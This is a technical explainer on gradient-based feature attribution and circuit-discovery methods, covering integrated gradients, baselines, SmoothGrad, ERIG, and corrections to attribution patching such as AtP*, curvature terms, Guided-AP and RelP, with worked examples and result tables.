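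Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Suppose the output is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is the smaller variable, so integrated gradients gives it the full score of 1 and gives $x_2$ a score of 0. Yet setting $x_2$ to zero would remove the entire output. Shapley values give each variable one half. Sundararajan and colleagues use this example and call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. The choice matters quite a lot when selecting which features to keep, because a cutoff based on integrated gradients would drop $x_2$ even though the output depends on it.

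### Steps, paths and baselines

In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over $m$ points. The formula that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend takes the gradient at the end of each step instead of the middle. With too few steps, the sum can be wrong even for a simple function. With five steps on the clipped function, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the average gradient is 0.4, and the score is 0.8 instead of the correct 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. If the scores don't add up to the change in output, as completeness requires, more steps are needed. This check can miss errors in individual scores that cancel out.

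The choice of path is harder to check, because completeness holds for any smooth path from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on grounds of symmetry. If two variables play interchangeable roles in the model and have equal values at both ends of the path, they should get equal scores, and the straight line is the only single path that always ensures this. But the argument doesn't rule out averaging over several paths. Shapley values do this, with each path restoring the features one at a time in a different order. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the proofs singling out integrated gradients all fix the type of method and the path in advance. The axioms therefore make the straight line a natural default, but they don't show that its scores are correct.

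The baseline probably matters most, because it defines the change to be explained. On the clipped function, $x$ gets a score of 1 with a baseline of 0, but a score of 0 with a baseline of 1.5, since the output is the same at 1.5 and 2. Both scores are correct for their baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image or a text whose embedding vectors are all zero. An output near zero isn't enough, because tiny changes to a picture of a microscope could bring the model's score for "elephant" to zero, and attributions that used this picture as the baseline would partly describe the microscope.

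With a black image as the baseline, a pixel that is already black doesn't change along the path, so its score is zero however the model uses it. If a model recognizes a black ball on a white background, the map would show nothing on the ball. Averaging over a set of random baselines avoids singling out one color in this way. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the scores then add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines, so the result still depends on which set the researcher chose.

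### Total contribution and local sensitivity

Because integrated gradients uses the whole path, two inputs that the model treats identically can get different rankings. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give an example of this. Their function jumps at some boundaries, which a standard network can't do, but this continuous version gives the same scores:

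$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2\max(0, x_1 - 1) + 3x_2 - 2\max(0, x_2 - 1).$$

When both inputs are above 1, this simplifies to $3x_1 + x_2$, so a small change in $x_1$ affects the output three times as much as the same change in $x_2$. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the following scores.

| Input | Gradient | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
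| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | 10 | 6 |

Srinivas and Fleuret call the first two rows counterintuitive. They prove that a method giving one score per input cannot, in general, both account for the full output and give the same scores wherever the model is linear with the same coefficients. A linear function of $D$ inputs has $D$ slopes and an intercept, so $D$ scores can't describe it completely.

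Still, the integrated gradients scores in the table correctly predict the effect of removing each feature. In this version of the function, setting $x_2$ to zero at (1.5, 1.5) lowers the output by exactly 3.5, and setting $x_1$ to zero lowers it by 2.5. A developer who plans to ablate a feature therefore needs integrated gradients, while the gradient is the right measure for predicting the effect of a small adjustment.

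Srinivas and Fleuret's remedy is to score the network's constants (its bias terms) as well as its inputs. In a network of ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the two sets of scores add up to the output without any baseline. But at $x = 2$ on the clipped function, the method attributes the whole output to the constant 1 and none of it to $x$. This describes the network accurately around that point, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the output depends on $x$.

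### Applying the method inside a network

Inside a language model, the baseline is usually the contrasting prompt, and the researcher has to decide what to interpolate. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, interpolate the input. Their method, EAP-IG, scores the connections between components, as attribution patching for edges does, but averages the gradient over several runs. If $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are component $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, the edge from $u$ to $v$ gets

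$$(z_u' - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big).$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, $L$ is a loss (such as minus the logit difference), and $\nabla_v L$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$. Each run on a blend of the two prompts gives the gradients for every edge at once. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$. The last of the five blends is the clean prompt, so the method needs five forward and five backward passes, plus a forward pass on the corrupted prompt. However many edges there are, this takes eleven passes, compared with three for attribution patching.

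Blending also makes KL divergence usable as the loss, since its gradient is zero on the clean prompt but generally not on the blends.

The other option is to interpolate the activations. In their work on circuits of SAE latents, Marks and colleagues move a layer's activations in steps from their clean values to their values on the other prompt, or to zero when there is only one prompt. Changing one layer's activations also changes what later layers receive, so each layer needs its own series of runs. With five steps and 12 layers, that is 60 gradient calculations instead of five. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* says this version takes slightly more compute than plain attribution patching, which is fair for a shallow model but not for a deep one. Hanna and colleagues found that it performed about as well as EAP-IG.

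Interpolating the input takes less computation, but it loses the exactness of the original method because the activations inside the network generally don't move in a straight line when the embeddings do. Suppose an input $x$ moves from 0 to 1, an internal activation is $h = x^2$, and the output is $h^2$. The gradient with respect to $h$ is $2h$, and its average over evenly spaced values of $x$ is 2/3. Multiplying by the change in $h$, which is 1, gives 2/3, but the output changes by 1. Adding steps doesn't remove the error, because the average converges to 2/3. Averaging over evenly spaced values of $h$ instead gives 1, which is correct.

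Interpolating activations is exact only when one feature moves at a time. Doing that for every feature would require the extra computation that gradients were meant to avoid, so researchers move all of a layer's features together. The scores then divide any interactions among the features, as in the example with the minimum, so a feature's score may differ from the effect of patching it alone.

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks with GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. They selected circuits of different sizes with each method, replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. They aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that kept at least 85% of the performance. EAP-IG's circuits did as well as attribution patching's on some tasks and better on others. Circuits chosen by real patching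 were sometimes better than both, so approximation error still made some circuits worse.

EAP-IG has since become a common choice, although the circuits it finds can vary with the sample of prompts. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to decide which parts of a model to change when editing a fact, on the grounds that saturation makes plain gradients fail in deep networks. That claim is too general, given how well plain attribution patching did in the tests by Kramár and colleagues.

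### Why gradients fluctuate between nearby inputs

Saturation involves differences between distant inputs, but an image classifier's gradients can also differ sharply between nearly identical images. A map of the gradient for each pixel usually looks speckled, with bright dots scattered over the background. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually added a tiny amount of random noise to an image and tracked the gradient for one pixel. The gradient changed a great deal along the way, although the first and last images looked the same and the model classified every image correctly.

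Gradients are noisy partly because a ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, so the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, even though the output doesn't. Training doesn't discourage these jumps, since the usual objective rewards correct outputs and ignores gradients. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) cites earlier findings that the problem gets worse with depth, until gradients at neighboring inputs start to resemble white noise.

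Consider the function

$$f(x) = x + 0.001\sin(1000x).$$

The function $f(x) = x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$ is never more than 0.001 away from $x$, so for practical purposes its output is just its input. But its gradient is $1 + \cos(1000x)$, which swings between 0 and 2 every time $x$ moves by about 0.003. Depending on the exact value of $x$, a gradient score could be double the sensible value of 1, or it could be 0, as if the feature had no effect.

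Training a network differently can reduce the noise in its gradients. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, repeatedly mask the input features with the smallest gradients during training and penalize the network if its predictions change. The trained network's gradients were closer to zero on most background pixels. On handwritten digits, removing the top-ranked pixels also reduced accuracy faster than in a normally trained network. But training took about three times as long on a standard set of small images. The procedure also produces a new network, so it can't explain one that already exists.

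### What smoothing removes

SmoothGrad leaves the network alone and averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input, each with different random noise:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla F(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

In the rippled example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 is enough to spread the copies over several ripples. The cosine term then averages to almost zero, leaving a gradient of about 1. An average over 50 copies is typically off by about 0.1. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

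As the number of copies grows, the result approaches the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, whose output at each point is a weighted average of the original model's outputs around that point. So SmoothGrad also blurs real thresholds. At $x = 1.1$, the clipped function is flat and its gradient is 0. With noise of 0.2, about 31% of the copies fall below 1, where the gradient is 1, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.31. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly describes the trade-off as a clearer map in exchange for slightly less precise local scores.

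SmoothGrad doesn't solve saturation either. At $x = 2$, the same noise would have to move a copy by five standard deviations to get below 1, so practically every copy has a gradient of zero. Larger noise would move some copies onto the slope, but it would also destroy the content of an image. Researchers can combine the methods by running integrated gradients on each noisy copy, but fifty copies with 200 steps each take 10,000 gradient calculations for one image.

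A clean map looks more convincing than a speckled one but isn't necessarily more accurate. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye, for example by checking whether the highlights fell on the object. They offer their explanation of the noise as a conjecture and acknowledge that the speckles might be real, because a network could depend on pixels scattered across the image. If so, smoothing removes accurate information from the map.

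Smoothing also preserves any bias in the method it is applied to, as *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows. Suppose one model outputs $x$, and another takes inputs that are 5 higher and subtracts 5 internally. Both give the same output, but multiplying the gradient by the input gives 1 for the first model at $x = 1$ and 6 for the second. Averaging the scores over noisy copies of the input still gives about 1 and 6.

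### Reweighting the gradients along the path

Myana and colleagues try to reduce noise within the path method itself. They describe a family of methods that divide the path into steps and share out the change in output at each step:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{k} w_i\big(g^{(k)}\big)\,\delta f^{(k)}.$$

Here $\delta f^{(k)}$ is the change in output during step $k$, $g^{(k)}$ is the gradient at that step, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, which preserves completeness. Integrated gradients roughly corresponds to weights proportional to the gradient. An earlier method, IDGI, uses the squared gradient. Their own method, entropy-regularized integrated gradients (ERIG), uses

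$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}.$$

These are the most even weights that still give a required amount of emphasis to features with large gradients. The temperature $\tau$ controls how even they are, and Myana and colleagues mostly set it to 3. The table shows the weights for two inputs that change by the same amount during a step.

| Gradients | Integrated gradients | IDGI | ERIG, $\tau = 3$ |
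|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 75% and 25% | 90% and 10% | 94% and 6% |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 75% and 25% | 90% and 10% | 51% and 49% |
| 0.3 and 0 | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% | 51% and 49% |

ERIG concentrates the score when the gradients are large, but when they are small, it treats the differences as noise and shares the score almost equally. In the last row, an input that the model does not use still gets nearly half the credit, which breaks a basic requirement that the other two methods meet. The weights also depend on the units of the output, since the first and second rows differ only by a factor of ten.

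Myana and colleagues measure noise with two estimators from image processing. LINV-C slides a small filter over the attribution map. The filter gives zero where the scores are constant or change steadily, and a large value at an isolated spike. The researchers convert the average squared response into an estimated noise variance $\sigma^2$ and report $-\log_{10}\sigma^2$, so each additional point means one-tenth the variance. LINV-P cuts the map into patches and estimates how much variation is left after removing the patterns the patches share.

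They compared six methods on six image classifiers, with 200 steps and a black baseline for the path methods. Besides integrated gradients, IDGI and SmoothGrad, they included Blur IG, whose path gradually brings a blurred image into focus, and Guided IG, whose path avoids large gradients. These are the results for one classifier, ResNet101.

| Method | LINV-C (higher is cleaner) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Overlap with the object | Gini (higher is more concentrated) | Histogram entropy (lower is more concentrated) |
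|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 6.6 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 5.9 |
| Blur IG | 6.6 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 5.7 |
| Guided IG | 8.0 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 4.6 |
| IDGI | 9.4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 4.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 10.1 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 6.7 |
| ERIG | 16.8 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 4.2 |

The insertion score measures how quickly the classifier becomes confident as the experimenters restore pixels in order of importance. ERIG scored about the same as IDGI, and its average lead across all classifiers and ranking tests was 0.44%. SmoothGrad's maps were less noisy than those of integrated gradients on all six classifiers, but they ranked pixels worse, with a lower insertion score on all six.

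ERIG had the largest Jaccard overlap between highlighted pixels and the object's outline on every classifier, though it never exceeded 0.17. Replacing the black baseline image with random noise cut ERIG's overlap from 0.13 to 0.03 on the EVA-02 classifier but hardly changed it on ResNet101. A variant that keeps the sign of each gradient raised the overlap to 0.18–0.25 but lowered the insertion score on every classifier, so these two measures of quality can conflict.

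The largest reported gains are in noise and stability, and they need the most caution. ERIG's noise score (LINV) was 6.7 to 10.5 points above the next best method's, but the score depends on the overall size of the attributions. Dividing every attribution in a map by 1,000 raises LINV by 6 points without changing the picture or the ranking. A very high temperature would also score well because it gives every pixel nearly the same attribution. The resulting map has almost no noise and barely changes with the input, but it doesn't show which pixels matter. Myana and colleagues found that the noise score kept improving as they raised the temperature, while the insertion and overlap results peaked at intermediate values. They warn against using the noise score alone.

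The stability results have a similar problem. Slight perturbations to the images changed ERIG's maps about 55 times less than those of the next best method, on average over three measures, but two of those measures depend on the size of the scores. On the third, which compares relative changes, ERIG's advantage ranged from 1.4 to 13 times.

Their most useful finding for other researchers may be that measures already used as stand-ins for noise disagree with each other and do not rank methods by noise. By several of these measures, a map counts as cleaner if it concentrates the scores on few pixels or compresses well as an image file. In the last two columns of the table, IDGI's map is the most concentrated by the Gini coefficient, while ERIG's is the most concentrated by histogram entropy. SmoothGrad's map is the most diffuse of the six by both measures, although it is the second cleanest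 by LINV. Across the 36 combinations of method and classifier, the rank correlation between LINV and the concentration measures was at most 0.66, and at most 0.43 without ERIG.

The mismatch arises because the Gini coefficient and the entropy ignore where the scores are. Shuffling all the pixels of a map turns an outline of a dog into random speckle but leaves both measures the same, while LINV would detect the difference.

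As evidence that LINV measures noise, Myana and colleagues report that it has correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 with two of the stability measures. Unlike the relative measure, these two also depend on the size of the scores, so part of the agreement may come from size alone. The correlation with the relative measure was 0.52 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.17 to 0.23 without ERIG. LINV also doesn't distinguish erroneous spikes from accurate ones. If a classifier really did rely on a few scattered pixels, an accurate map would get a poor noise score.

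## Correcting attribution patching

Averaging gradients along a path reduces saturation, but it requires running the model several times and treats every feature alike. Other methods target attribution patching's errors more directly. AtP\* recalculates the steps where a gradient is least accurate, and a second-order correction accounts for curvature, which the gradient omits. Guided correction learns from a few exact measurements, while relevance patching changes the rules of the backward pass.

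### Recomputing the attention softmax

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP\* (AtP is short for attribution patching) to find important features that the plain method misses. Its first change concerns queries and keys, whose effects can saturate in the softmax. Plain attribution patching approximates everything after a query or key with a straight line, while AtP\* computes the softmax exactly and approximates only what comes after it. For a query, the steps are:

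1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the keys and attention weights.
2. Run it on the contrasting prompt and store the queries.
3. Combine a stored query with the clean keys to get the attention weights that the patch would produce.
4. Multiply the change in each weight by the metric's gradient with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

If $A_k$ is the attention weight on token $k$ and $F$ is the output metric, the score is

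$$\sum_k \big(A_k^{\text{patched}} - A_k^{\text{clean}}\big)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial A_k}.$$

In the earlier example of a saturated head, patching a key lowers one token's attention weight by 0.88, while the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.003. AtP\* calculates the 0.88 drop correctly. If the metric rises by 0.5 per unit of that weight, this token contributes −0.44 to the key's score under AtP\*, compared with −0.002 using the gradient alone.

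Keys take more work to correct than queries, because patching a key changes the attention weights for every later token that can attend to it. Handling each key separately would take computation proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues found a shortcut that reduces this to the square, as in ordinary attention, so correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

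On the prompts about Barcelona and Beijing in Pythia-12B, this change produced most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components. But it applies only to the head's own softmax. If a patch works by altering what later heads attend to, AtP\* still approximates those heads' softmaxes with a straight line.

### Exposing effects that cancel

The second change, GradDrop, deals with features whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time setting the gradient through one layer's output to zero. This amounts to holding that layer's output at its clean value. If the indirect effect goes through that layer, it disappears from the estimate and leaves the direct effect visible. The final score is

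$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell\big|,$$

where $\hat I_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the feature's own layer removes its effect altogether.

The earlier neuron has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If attribution patching overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives 0.01 instead. In a 12-layer model where the indirect effect goes through one later layer, GradDrop gives 1.00 when it blocks that layer, 0 when it blocks the neuron's own layer, and 0.01 when it blocks any of the other ten. The GradDrop score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.01)/11, or 0.10.

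The exact match is a coincidence. If the gradient had been right, the score would have been 0.18, so GradDrop is better for deciding which features to check than for measuring their effects. It also helps less in deeper models. The same neuron would score 0.04 in a model with 36 layers, such as Pythia-12B.

The extra backward passes are the most compute-intensive part of AtP\*, although reusing intermediate results nearly halves their number. Because near-cancellation rarely persists across prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend the full method only for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they suggest using the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

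### A limit on what is still missing

AtP\* can still miss a feature, so Kramár and colleagues estimate how large a missed effect could be. They set aside the top features (1,024 in their examples) and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining feature, they compare the average effect of subsets that contain it with that of subsets that don't. They then use a statistical test on these differences to set an upper limit on the largest missed effect, at a chosen confidence level.

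Each run gives some evidence about every remaining feature, which keeps the test's compute manageable. Compared with ordinary patching, the test saves even more compute when there are many prompt pairs, because each subset can use a different pair.

The test assumes that effects roughly add up, which fails for two features that are perfect backups for each other. Neither has any effect alone, but if each subset includes any given feature with probability $p$, the method estimates an effect of $p$ for both. This bias is small when the subsets are small.

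### Adding the curvature

AtP\* repairs known weak points one at a time. Zhang and Wang instead correct for whatever nonlinearity follows the feature. Attribution patching's error consists of the Taylor terms that it drops:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

The first term is half the curvature along the patch, where $\delta$ is again the change in activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The correction adds this term to the original estimate, which leaves the second term, the remainder, as the error. If $L_3$ is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes along the patch, the remainder is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$, so it shrinks quickly as patches get smaller.

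For example, suppose the output metric is $M(a) = a^2$ and $a$ changes from 1 to 2. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates a change of 2. The second derivative is also 2, so the curvature term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 1^2 = 1$ and the corrected estimate is 3. The true change is $4 - 1 = 3$.

In a large network, $H$ has too many entries to compute in full, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$, called a Hessian-vector product. A first backward pass computes the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by $\delta$ gives a single number, and a second backward pass computes how that number changes with the activation, which is $H\delta$. Multiplying $H\delta$ by $\delta$ gives the curvature. In Zhang and Wang's timings on GPT-2 and two Pythia models, the correction took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as plain attribution patching.

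The correction has to use the curvature of the whole remaining network. Zhang and Wang also tried the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, which is much easier to calculate. It had almost no correlation with the network's curvature (r = 0.04), and correcting with it produced errors above 750%.

Curvature at the starting point also gives little information about the function far from that point. The multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps, computes the gradient and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the results. The upper bound on the total remainder then falls in proportion to $1/K^2$. This table shows the results of each version on three simple functions.

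| Estimated change | $a^2$, from 1 to 2 | $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, from 2 to 0 | Attention weight, score from 8 to −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 2 | 0 | −0.003 |
| One-step correction | 3 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Five-step correction | 3 | −0.8 | −0.95 |
| True change | 3 | −1 | −0.88 |

On the clipped function in the third column, the one-step correction still returns 0, because the slope and curvature at 2 are both zero. With five steps, the last two start on the sloping part and bring the estimate to −0.8. This improvement comes entirely from the gradients, because the function is straight on both sides of its corner and the curvature terms are zero. On the attention weight, which is smooth, the one-step correction moves the estimate in the right direction but recovers only about 2% of the true change.

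### Accuracy and cost by model size

Zhang and Wang compared these corrections with integrated gradients on attention heads. They again measured the error on the five most important heads, as a share of the range of true effects. They ran integrated gradients with ten steps, which takes as many backward passes per head as the five-step correction.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
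|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters), IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |
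| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

Zhang and Wang ran both the five-step correction and integrated gradients on nine combinations of model and task. The two methods were statistically tied on seven, and the correction did better on the other two. On Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

The errors on factual recall are hard to explain. Integrated gradients that move one head at a time should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, yet ten steps left an error of about 41% on Gemma-2-2B. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Either some heads' effects change very sharply along the path, or the estimates and the "true" effects don't measure quite the same thing. The comparison between methods is probably more informative than the absolute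 errors.

Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters or more, but this applies only to the version that moves one head at a time. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so using ten steps for each requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and they estimate that a single task would take about 25 days on one GPU. EAP-IG remains feasible at that size because it moves all components together, but its scores include interactions between them.

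Speeding up the second-order correction creates the same problem. One Hessian-vector product can cover every head at once, and Zhang and Wang give this as the reason the method scales. But each head's curvature term then includes its interactions with all the others. Suppose the output is $a \times b$, both inputs are 1, and we want the effect of setting only $a$ to 0. The true effect is −1, which the gradient predicts exactly. The all-at-once correction adds half of the interaction between $a$ and $b$ and gives −0.5. This matches the Shapley value of one half, but it is wrong for someone who plans to remove $a$ alone. The accuracy results count computation separately for each head, so they may not carry over to the faster version.

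Scoring neurons after their activation function also reduces the error, and takes less compute than correcting the scores. Kramár and colleagues note that patching a neuron before or after the function has the same true effect. But in Pythia-410M, attribution patching's median error was 35% before the function and 4% after it. The one-step correction lowered the 35% only to 12%. Researchers who score neurons after the activation function therefore hardly need the correction. The same may be true of SAE latents. In two layers of GPT-2, attribution patching's uncorrected scores for latents on IOI had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the true effects.

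Zhang and Wang also report that the one-step correction reduced the error on Pythia-410M's heads by 77%, compared with 34% for AtP\*. This comparison is weak evidence, because they wrote their own version of AtP\* and their description of GradDrop doesn't match the original. They also list AtP\* as needing no more compute than attribution patching, although the original AtP\* needs extra backward passes for GradDrop.

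### Flagging unreliable scores

The curvature can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score,

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|},$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is attribution patching's estimate. Despite the name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. In the example with $a^2$, $\tilde R$ is 0.5, and the estimate of 2 is indeed off by half its size. A value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

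The proposed Screen–Flag–Fix workflow runs attribution patching on every component, flags those with $\tilde R$ above a threshold, and corrects only those. On IOI in GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. In three other models, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 7–19% of components, and correcting them reduced the median error by 10–30%.

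These savings don't extend to the one-step correction, because its size is half of $|\delta^\top H\,\delta|$, so anyone who has computed $\tilde R$ for a component already has it. The workflow makes more sense if the fix takes more compute, such as the multi-step correction or a real patch. A real patch also works where the one-step correction fails. For the saturated attention weight in the table, $\tilde R$ is 5, which is high enough to flag the problem clearly, but the one-step correction leaves almost all of the error.

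The warning can also fail. On the clipped function, the ratio is undefined (0/0). Zhang and Wang flag any component with an estimate of zero, which would catch this case. But if the flat part had a tiny constant slope, $\tilde R$ would be 0 and the feature would pass as reliable.

The workflow identified the layer 4 head in GPT-2 that attribution patching had ranked 27th, although its true effect was the 7th largest. The head's $\tilde R$ was 1.32. The correction moved it up to 12th and raised its estimated effect from 0.17 to 0.40, still below the true effect of 0.77. After correction, the 20 highest-scoring heads were the 20 with the largest true effects.

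### Learning from a few exact measurements

Patching a few features shows their true effects and how far off attribution patching was for each. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, an October 2026 preprint from an overlapping team, uses these errors to correct the estimates for unpatched features. Its method, Guided-AP, relies on patterns like those in the GPT-2 test mentioned earlier, where four components accounted for 80% of the test error. Attribution patching tended to misjudge the same components in the same direction on other prompts.

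On a single prompt, the method spends 256 patches on the neurons of one layer:

1. Run attribution patching on all the neurons.
2. Divide them into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates, and patch a random sample from each group, 64 neurons in all.
3. Find the median error in the sample and add it to the estimate of every neuron that remains unpatched.
4. Use the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

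The method gives patched neurons their exact effects and adds the median sampled error to the estimates for the other neurons. It uses the median because a few errors are huge. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.90, the median is 0.02, but the mean is about 0.20, and adding the mean would make almost every estimate worse.

The sample also has to be representative. In the preprint, taking the median from the neurons with the largest estimates gave a larger error than no shift in eight of nine settings, and nearly doubled the error on IOI in Gemma-2-9B.

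The next table shows how much Guided-AP reduced the average error, compared with using the same running time to patch more of the components with the largest estimates.

| Model | IOI | Factual recall | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17% | 18% | 14% |

The error was already small before these reductions. In a smaller comparison on Gemma-2-9B, attribution patching's errors added up to 1.4–1.8% of the total effect, and Guided-AP lowered this to 0.7–1.2%. The shift also does little to improve a list of the most important neurons, because both approaches patch the neurons with the largest estimates. Both found nearly all of the ten largest effects on Gemma-2-9B. Guided-AP is more useful when accurate estimates are needed for thousands of minor neurons.

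The preprint's timings raise a harder question about the second-order correction. This table shows the results for one layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B on factual recall.

| Method | Seconds per layer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.28 | 1.83% |
| Guided-AP | 1.30 | 1.23% |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 18.7 | 1.76% |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 169 | 1.76% |
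| Patching every neuron | 53 | 0% |

Here the five-step correction of 256 neurons took three times as long as patching all 14,336 exactly. This may be partly due to how the programs ran. In a separate measurement on a Qwen3 model, patches ran in batches of 16 while Hessian-vector products ran one at a time, and one product took as long as about 15 patches. A better implementation might narrow the gap, but the correction is only worth using if it takes less time than exact patching.

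When researchers study many prompts, they usually want each head's average effect. In this case, Guided-AP makes 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts, estimates each measured head's average error, and adds it to the head's average score on new prompts, without patching anything on those prompts. This reduced the error of the averages by 75–79% for factual recall in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but increased it by 52% for IOI in Qwen2.5-7B.

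A correction to an average helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 reduces the error to 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 increases it to 0.15. The calibration step measured heads on prompts where the heads' estimates were large, so the measured errors may not have been typical. The preprint describes this as a likely cause of the failure on IOI.

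Guided-AP can also use the calibration prompts to choose which heads to patch on new prompts, but the average error is not enough for this. Suppose attribution patching overestimates a head's score by 1 on half the prompts and underestimates it by 1 on the other half. The average error is zero, so the head's average score needs no correction, but its score on every prompt is badly wrong. Guided-AP therefore predicts the size of the error separately from its direction.

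With 16 patches per prompt and a projected 10,000 prompts, this selection reduced the error on IOI by 12% in Qwen3-8B but increased it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with patching the largest estimates using the same total compute. Where correcting averages helped, it took between about 500 and 2,700 prompts to make up for the compute used in calibration, and choosing what to patch often took many more. With only a hundred prompts, it was always better to skip the calibration and patch more heads.

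### Replacing the gradient with relevance rules

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps attribution patching's formula but replaces the number that multiplies the change in activation. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, take that number from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's predictions. That method divides the output among the units of each earlier layer in turn, using a rule for each type of layer. The rules aim to keep the total the same from layer to layer.

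One rule covers GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's neurons. GELU multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with $x$. Because both factors depend on $x$, the gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\big[x\,\Phi(x)\big] = \Phi(x) + x\,\Phi'(x).$$

The rule treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant and keeps only the first part of the gradient. At $x = -0.75$, the two parts are 0.227 and −0.226, so the gradient is almost zero and attribution patching would attribute almost no effect to the input. The rule uses a coefficient of 0.227 instead. Setting $x$ to 0 raises the output from −0.170 to 0, and the rule predicts this exactly, since 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.170.

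The rule is exact for a change to zero, because $\Phi(x)$ is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point. For small changes, the gradient is more accurate. Moving $x$ from −0.75 to −0.85 changes the output by only 0.002, but the rule predicts a change of −0.023.

Other rules treat attention weights and the divisor in normalization as constants, or split the credit for a product equally between its two factors. In code, most of these rules amount to marking certain quantities as constant before an ordinary backward pass. RelP therefore takes no more compute than attribution patching, although the researcher has to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

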